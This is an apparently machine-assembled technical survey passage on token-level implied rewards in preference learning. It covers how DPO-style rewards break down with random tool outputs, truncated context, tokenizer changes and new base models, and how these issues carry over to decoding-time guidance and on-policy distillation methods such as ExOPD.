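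Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also prove that if a learner can sample completions or use a verifier, any policy's advantage function can serve as an optimal reward for steps. For text, this follows from potential shaping, because a policy's advantage is the original reward shaped with that policy's value function. VinePPO, for example, estimates advantages using completions sampled from the current policy.

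Jia, Rakhlin and Xie suggest that where step feedback works better in practice, the cause is probably the training algorithm and not a lack of information in the outcomes. The comparison of DDPO with RTO fits this view, since both used the same reward totals and kind of labels, and only the timing of the rewards differed. RTO also matched PPO's AlpacaEval 2 performance with about an eighth of the data and kept improving after PPO had levelled off. Proposition 3.2 doesn't explain this improvement over PPO, because RTO used no feedback on individual tokens.

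## Where the equivalence fails: tools, shortened context and new models

The methods above assume that a model writes its whole response without interruption. But a chatbot's user replies between turns, and an *agent*, a model that acts through tools such as a search engine, receives text that it did not write. Zhang reports that an agent's task typically takes 10 to more than 100 turns, and cites one software-repair set-up that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Tools and users can make the next state random, and shortening the context can leave a state with several possible parents. Changing the tokenizer or base model causes neither problem, but token rewards computed for the old model may be wrong for the new one.

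### Random replies from tools and users

Suppose a model completes a tool call with token $a$ after transcript $s$, and the tool returns output $o$. The next state is $s'=(s,a,o)$. If the transcript keeps everything and marks which text came from the tool, $s$, $a$ and $o$ can all be recovered from $s'$, so an arrival-state reward can still express any transition reward. A state-action reward cannot depend on $o$, so it can capture only the average of the transition reward over possible outputs.

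For example, suppose a model can write A to run a web search or B to answer from memory. The search finds a useful page 30 percent of the time. The model then writes the only answer available to it, which scores 5 with the page and 0 without it. Searching therefore scores 1.5 on average, while an answer from memory always scores 1. The reference policy searches half the time, and $\beta=1$.

The soft Bellman equation needs one change, which is to take an ordinary average over the tool's outputs. The implied token reward of the optimal policy becomes

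$$\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=r(s_t,a_t)+\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]-V(s_t).$$

The expected value of the next state no longer cancels against the value of the state that actually follows. Adding and subtracting $V(s_{t+1})$ at each step gives

$$\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}=G_r(y)-V(x)-\sum_t\Big(V(s_{t+1})-\mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\mid s_t,a_t\big]\Big).$$

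The last sum measures luck. In the example, the soft value after the search is 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, with an average of 1.5, so the luck is +3.5 or −1.5. The soft value of the prompt is 1.281, so both search transcripts have an implied total of 1.5 − 1.281 = 0.219. The totals should be equal because the model made the same choice in both. But judges who go by the final score prefer the successful search 99 percent of the time. The DPO loss has no term for luck, so training with it credits the result to the model's tokens.

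The table compares ways of training the example policy. The DPO data consist of comparisons between searches and answers from memory, and the searches succeed at their usual rate.

| Policy | Probability of searching | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.500 | 1.250 |
| Optimal policy | 0.622 | 1.281 |
| DPO, counting only the model's own tokens | 0.483 | 1.241 |
| Whole-response formula, treating tool output as the model's own text | 0.943 | 0.996 |

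DPO makes searching less likely than it is under the reference policy, because searches win only 48 percent of comparisons. Their few large successes raise the average score much more than the win rate. The whole-response formula makes searching too likely, because it weights the search results exponentially, as if the model could learn to make the search succeed more often. Both policies do worse than the reference policy.

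Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, derived an equivalent expression for models that use tools. They prove that, with probability at least 0.9, the size of the total luck is at most

$$4\Big(\sum_h\sigma_h^2\Big)^{1/2},$$

where $\sigma_h^2$ is the variance of the soft value after tool call $h$, given the transcript so far. With ten calls that each have a standard deviation of 0.1, the bound is 1.26. That is as large as the score differences in the two-token example, even though each call adds little.

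For mathematics, Xiong and colleagues point out that running the same code usually gives the same output. The luck is then zero, and the only change DPO requires is to leave the interpreter's output out of the log ratio. They trained models this way over several rounds, generating new solutions each time. Gemma-1.1-it-7B improved from 77.5 to 83.9 percent on GSM8K and from 46.1 to 51.2 percent on MATH. Gemma-2-it-9B gained 2.2 and 3.5 points. The starting scores come from models already fine-tuned on worked solutions, so the gains reflect the whole training procedure more than the treatment of tool output.

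Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that their loss is biased when a person or another language model supplies the replies. They suggest training a value network to estimate the luck and subtracting it inside the loss, but this would lose much of DPO's simplicity. REINFORCE doesn't need the correction because luck averages zero for a given state and action, so it makes the gradient noisier without changing its average.

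*Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) tries to avoid the problem by penalizing changes in how often the agent takes each action in each state. The unknown transition probabilities then cancel, and the final loss gives later turns less weight. But its closed-form solution makes high-scoring state-action pairs exponentially more common than under the reference policy. In the search example, the agent would have to reach the successful result more often relative to the failed one, which no policy can do.

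### Judging the decision or the outcome

DPO's mistake in the search example depends on judges rewarding luck. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, define the luck of a transition as

$$\big[r_t+V^*(s_{t+1})\big]-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$$

and remove it from their regret model. The regret that remains is $V^*(s_t)-Q^*(s_t,a_t)$, which depends only on the decision. Under this model, buying a lottery ticket is still a bad decision if the ticket wins.

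In the search example, searching has a regret of 0 and answering from memory has a regret of 0.5. Judges who follow the regret model prefer the search 62 percent of the time, whether it succeeds or fails. Fitting DPO's loss to their choices gives a search probability of 0.622, which is the optimal value. The regret and summed-reward models predict the same preferences between complete chatbot responses to one prompt, but in this example DPO finds the best policy if judges follow the regret model and misses it if they follow the summed-reward model.

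*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) turns this into a general method. It uses the policy's log probabilities as advantages, and proves that the method recovers the optimal policy given unlimited comparisons from judges who follow the regret model. The proof allows random transitions. On simulated robot manipulation tasks, the method matched earlier reinforcement learning methods and ran 1.6 times as fast. With more comparisons per segment of behaviour, it beat them on five of six tasks.

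It is less clear whether people ignore luck. Knox and colleagues collected human preferences in a grid world where nothing was random, so the data can't show how people treat luck. They suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, and that instructions or the interface could influence which. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) cites the same 2022 work as evidence for both regret and a model based on the change in expected return, even though the two differ when transitions are random. Luck does affect an automatic check of the final answer, because the check depends only on the outcome.

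Tools with random outputs also make it harder to estimate a step's value by sampling completions. VinePPO relies on feeding a prefix back to the model, but that doesn't undo an agent's outside actions, such as deleting a file or buying a ticket. Zhang recommends that researchers report whether they restored the text, the model's exact internal state or the outside environment. Repeating runs that are meant to be identical would show how much of the measured credit is noise.

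### When different histories look the same

Long tasks can exceed the amount of text a model can read at once, so developers drop older text or replace it with a summary. Different histories can then produce the same visible context. The current context and the chosen token may still completely determine the next context, but the next context no longer shows which history led to it.

Suppose that in the two-token example, the system deletes the first token before the model chooses the second. The prefixes A and B merge into one state, and the second token's reward can't depend on which came first. For any per-token reward on the visible context,

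$$G_r(AA)-G_r(AB)=G_r(BA)-G_r(BB).$$

The actual differences are 2 and 0, so no such reward can reproduce the four scores. An arrival-state reward is even more limited than a state-action reward, which can at least differ between the two first tokens. Both first tokens lead to the same visible text, so their arrival-state rewards must be equal, and AA must have the same total as BA.

The policy has the same limitation. With a uniform reference policy and $\beta=1$, the best policy without access to the first token when choosing the second picks A with probability 0.637 for the first token and 0.781 for the second. Its penalized return is 1.152, compared with 1.240 for the original optimal policy. The best probability for the second token depends on how often the policy starts with A. The visible state doesn't contain enough information to calculate this best probability by working backward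 from the finished responses with the soft Bellman equation.

Some results still hold if the training program keeps the full log. REINFORCE gives the correct gradient for the final score when it computes each token's probability from the context the model saw, and potential shaping terms still cancel along the log. But the converse fails if rewards have to depend on visible states. If a token reward depends on the full history, the program must use the full history as its state, even if the model sees only a summary.

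Merging histories can be harmless if they lead to the same future. *RTPO* (2026) considers agents whose environment responds only to tool calls, so two histories that differ only in the model's private reasoning have the same optimal continuation value. This assumes the policy can act optimally without the deleted reasoning, but a real model may have used that reasoning to work out its next step. If the objective penalizes departing from a reference policy, the two histories' soft values can also differ, because the reference policy's next-token probabilities depend on the reasoning in its context.

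Missing context can even hide whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang proves this with an unobserved variable that determines both the action and what would have happened under a different one. Suppose a note names which of two files an agent should edit, but the saved transcript omits the note. The agent follows the note and always succeeds, earning one point and choosing each file half the time. If editing the first file always works, while editing the second works only when the note names it, the first file is better by half a point on average. If the files' roles are reversed, the first file is worse by half a point, but the saved transcripts are the same.

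Even restoring the note to the transcript wouldn't be enough, because the agent never tries the other file. The developer would have to restore the environment and test both edits with the same note.

### The same text with another tokenizer

A *tokenizer* splits text into tokens. One tokenizer might split "unhappy" into "un" and "happy", while another treats it as a single token. A score for the finished text applies to models using either tokenizer without conversion. But only the first model reaches a prefix ending in "un" while writing this word, so the two models' token rewards belong to different states and actions.

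When one tokenizer splits "unhappy" into "un" and "happy" and another keeps it as a single token, the reward for the single token is simply the sum of the rewards for the two pieces in the same context. To convert in the other direction, the developer has to choose how to divide the reward between "un" and "happy", because the total doesn't determine the split. If the tokenizers put boundaries in different places, the developer can match the sums only at the boundaries they share.

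In the two-token example, if a second tokenizer has single tokens for AA, AB, BA and BB, DPO's implied rewards for them are the old totals of 0.760, −1.240, −0.240 and −0.240. A developer can recover the original token rewards from these totals by calculating soft values at the missing prefixes A and B, but this also requires the reference policy's probabilities.

Guiding a model during generation requires rewards for all the tokens it might choose, including those that don't appear in the final response, and matching the sum of rewards along one finished text doesn't provide those rewards.

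States and actions can also be equivalent in theory but look different to a neural network. Mu, Shen and Shu (2026) tested this on web tasks in *Your Policy Is Secretly a Harness*. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Qwen model with one *harness* (the set of prompts, tools and control programs around a model), then changed how the harness presented the task. The available actions, rewards, transitions and reference probabilities stayed the same, so the optimal decisions did too.

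| Presentation | States where the most probable action changed | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 85.0% |
| Action menu as a list | 9.2% | 86.0% |
| Action codes shifted | 27.7% | 57.1% |
| Order of input fields reversed | 52.0% | 19.2% |

A reward defined by the meaning of each action would have been the same in every row, but the trained model's preferences depended strongly on how the task was presented. Token rewards computed from a trained model's probabilities can therefore change with the presentation, even when the task does not.

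### A new base model

Developers often replace an old base model with a better one and want to keep what they learned from earlier preference data. If the new model uses the same tokenizer and writes uninterrupted text, the state, state-action and transition forms of the reward still coincide. But the correct implied token rewards change, because each one depends on how the reference policy would finish the response.

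Suppose the new reference policy chooses B after A with probability 0.9 and otherwise matches the old one. The four scores stay the same, and $\beta=1$. The new soft values are

$$V(A)=\log(0.1e^2+0.9e^0)=0.494,\qquad V(B)=1,\qquad V(x)=0.779.$$

| Prefix entered | Implied reward, old reference | Implied reward, new reference |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.194 | −0.285 |
| B | −0.240 | 0.221 |
| AA | 0.566 | 1.506 |
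| AB | −1.434 | −0.494 |
| BA | 0 | 0 |
| BB | 0 | 0 |

The ranking of the two opening tokens reverses. Starting with A used to leave a good chance of AA, but the new model usually follows A with B and scores zero. The judges' preferences and the differences between response totals haven't changed. Each response's implied total is 0.461 higher under the new reference, so the two columns differ by potential shaping.

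Mu and colleagues show that different rewards, references and even transition rules can produce the same optimal policy, so a trained policy's probabilities aren't enough to separate these influences. Dividing those probabilities by the correct old reference's probabilities removes that reference's direct effect on the current token, but not its effect on the value of later text.

The table compares the correct policy with a shortcut that multiplies the new model's probability for each token by the exponential of the old reward and normalizes at every step.

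| Policy | Probability of first A | Probability of AA | Penalized return |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reference policy | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.600 |
| Old token rewards applied step by step | 0.607 | 0.274 | 0.670 |
| Old response totals with planning | 0.376 | 0.170 | 0.779 |

The shortcut produces AA more often than the correct policy does, but it also starts with A too often and frequently produces AB. It achieves only about 40 percent of the possible improvement in penalized return.

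The old token rewards are still usable, because their response totals still differ by the right amounts. What the shortcut leaves out is planning. The correct policy is

$$\tilde\pi^*(a\mid s)\propto\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{\hat r(s,a)/\beta}\,W(T(s,a)),$$

where $\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the new reference policy, $\hat r$ is the old implied token reward, and

$$W(s')=\mathbb{E}_{\tilde\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big[e^{(\text{remaining old rewards})/\beta}\mid s'\big].$$

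Under the old reference policy, $W$ equals 1 at every prefix because DPO normalizes its token rewards that way. Under the new reference policy, $W$ is 0.391 after A and 1 after B. Including $W$ lowers the probability of starting with A from 0.607 to 0.376. The shortcut gives the correct probabilities for the second token without $W$, because no tokens follow it.

A developer can estimate $W$ by sampling completions, or train the new model with reinforcement learning, using the old response totals as rewards, with a penalty for departing from the new reference. The old rewards can also stay on individual tokens if the algorithm uses the full undiscounted reward-to-go. All these options assume that the old totals are accurate for the new model's responses. Razin and colleagues' results with paraphrases give reason to doubt this, because a new base model may word the same answer differently.

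### Guiding one model with another's token scores

Several methods skip further training of the main model and adjust its probabilities as it writes. Rafailov and colleagues describe a group of them with the formula

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{proxy}}(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right)^k,$$

where $k$ sets the strength of the guidance. In *proxy tuning*, the ratio compares a small tuned model with its untuned version, and the result guides a larger model. Rafailov and colleagues interpret the log ratio as the small model's implied advantage, so the method adds that advantage to the large model's log probabilities. This is the shortcut in the two-token example when $k=1$, and it has the same limitation. The advantage reflects how the small reference model would continue, while the large model may continue differently.

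*Decoding-time realignment* uses the same formula with one model as both base and reference. Changing $k$ then adjusts how strongly preference training affects the output, without retraining. The result is also approximate for responses longer than one token. In the original two-token example, $k=2$ gives the first A a probability of 0.704, while training with half the penalty, $\beta=½$, would give 0.790. The two differ because the step-by-step formula doubles the old advantages but doesn't recalculate the soft values for a policy that can depart further from the reference.

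GenARM, a method for text models, instead trains a separate model whose token log probabilities serve as rewards. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models*, use the same kind of guidance for models that answer questions about images. Their method, TITA, trains a small reward model $\pi_r$ on preference pairs using a DPO-style loss without a reference policy. While writing, it uses

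$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_{\text{base}}(a\mid s)\,\pi_r(a\mid s)^\lambda.$$

Chen and colleagues present this as the next-token form of a distribution that multiplies the base model's probability for the whole response by the reward model's. But that distribution is normalized once over all possible responses, while TITA normalizes at every token. In the running example with the new base, TITA with a perfectly trained reward model would give AA a probability of 0.274, as the shortcut does, rather than the 0.170 from whole-response weighting.

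They also claim that this kind of reward model can guide a base model to any distribution that a conventional reward model could produce with the usual penalty. Suitable token weights do exist for one fixed base model, but they may not work for another, because its continuations have different soft values. The result therefore doesn't establish that a single reward model can guide many base models correctly, although TITA's design makes such combinations easy to run.

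TITA creates preference pairs without human labels by having the base model answer questions about altered copies of an image and combine the answers. It treats the combined answer as preferred to the original one. With a 1.5-billion-parameter reward model guiding LLaVA-1.5, Chen and colleagues report gains of 8.6 percent on MMVet, a broad test of visual question answering, and 6.7 percent on POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the image. Training the reward model took 0.4 hours, compared with 6.8 to 16.4 hours for three methods that retrained the main model. These results show that approximate guidance can improve performance with little training time. Measuring how much performance the approximation loses would require a comparison with whole-response weighting.

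TITA also converts between tokenizers. It turns the reward model's most probable tokens into text, splits that text with the main model's tokenizer and transfers the probabilities. If one token becomes several, its probability applies to all the pieces together, so it doesn't determine how strongly to favour the first piece, which might also begin many other words.

### On-policy distillation

Token log ratios have become a common training signal in *on-policy distillation*, in which a student model writes responses and learns from a teacher's probabilities for its tokens. "On-policy" means that the student learns from its own text, including its own mistakes. The standard token reward is

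$$\log\frac{\pi_T(y_t\mid s_t)}{\pi(y_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_T$ is the teacher and $\pi$ is the student. Maximizing the expected sum of these rewards makes the student's response distribution match the teacher's.

*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) connects this with the penalized objective by adding and subtracting the log probability under any third model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The reward becomes $\log(\pi_T/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, with an equally weighted penalty for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ terms cancel, so the choice of reference doesn't affect ordinary distillation.

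Their method, ExOPD, multiplies the reward by $\lambda>1$ but leaves the penalty unchanged. This pushes the student beyond the teacher in the direction that leads from the reference to the teacher. At the level of whole responses, the target is proportional to

$$\pi_T(y\mid x)^\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{1-\lambda}.$$

The choice of reference model now matters. Yang and colleagues use the student's starting model by default, but when a large teacher trains a smaller student, they get better results using the teacher as it was before reinforcement learning. The log ratio then reflects only what that training changed, not differences between the large and small models. The drawbacks are that the earlier model must be available and takes more computation to run.

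In one experiment, separate versions of Qwen3-4B were trained with reinforcement learning in different subjects, then distilled into the original model. Across four mathematics and three programming benchmarks, ExOPD was the only method tested that produced a single student consistently better than all its specialist teachers. It also beat ordinary distillation when distilling a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model into smaller ones.

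Later papers use different versions of ExOPD as a baseline. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) uses the student's starting model as the reference, while *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts* (2026) uses the teacher's base model. Their ExOPD scores are not directly comparable unless those two models are the same.

The exact gradient for distillation weights each token by the sum of log ratios from that token to the end of the response. Yang and colleagues note that current implementations usually keep only the token's own log ratio. They call this a discount factor of 0 because it ignores all later rewards. In ordinary distillation, both weightings have the same ideal solution if the student can copy the teacher exactly, because matching every next-token distribution also matches the distribution over whole responses.

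This reassurance disappears when $\lambda$ differs from 1. *The Teacher Is a Direction, Not a Destination* (2026) derives the target at one fixed prefix:

$$\pi(a\mid s)\propto\pi_T(a\mid s)^\lambda\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)^{1-\lambda}.$$

This is the same formula as decoding-time realignment, with $\lambda$ in place of $k$. In the original two-token example, with the optimal policy as the teacher, $\lambda=2$ again gives the first A a probability of 0.704 instead of 0.790. At $\lambda=1.25$, the value used in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, the error is much smaller, with a probability of 0.632 instead of 0.654. Such errors can add up over more tokens in long responses.

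A related method, Direct-OPD, transfers a teacher's improvement to a different student. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) uses the log ratio of a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher's probabilities after and before reinforcement learning. The students included a 7-billion-parameter model from the same family and two Qwen3 models. The paper reports improvements even in students already stronger than the trained teacher, which copying the teacher's answers would not explain.

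Direct-OPD keeps the student near its own starting model, so it faces the new-base problem. *D²-OPD* (2026) notes that its target need not lie on ExOPD's path from the reference through the teacher. *Waypoint-OPD* (2026) describes a sequence-level objective but notes that, in practice, Direct-OPD uses each log ratio as an immediate token reward. When the reward and penalty have equal weights, this is the same shortcut as in the new-base example.

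The log ratio may also be an imperfect measure of what the teacher's training rewarded. *Waypoint-OPD* notes that the ratio recovers the reward, up to scale and a constant for each prompt, only if the teacher has reached the optimum of a penalized objective. A limited number of training steps may leave the teacher well short of that optimum. *Not Every Token Is Worth Distilling* (2026) describes another approximation in Direct-OPD, which evaluates the student's most probable candidates at each prefix and treats both the prefix and the candidate list as fixed. Its reward update therefore leaves out how a token changes the chance of reaching later prefixes.

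Some methods add part of the later rewards back into each token's reward. TOP-D, for example, adds the average of all later token rewards, according to *SAVOR* (2026). This still differs from reward-to-go, which adds their sum, because an average gives 1,000 later tokens the same combined weight as one.

TOP-D also limits extreme penalties. If the teacher gives a token one millionth of the student's probability, the ordinary log-ratio reward is −13.8. TOP-D replaces the teacher's probability with a mixture of the teacher's and student's. An equal mixture reduces the penalty to about −0.69 but changes the response totals. ExOPD can make such extremes worse because it multiplies every teacher-reference ratio by the same factor. *REOPD* (2026) therefore adjusts the scaling according to how reliable each token's reward appears, after finding that a single factor had to be chosen separately for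 each training setting.
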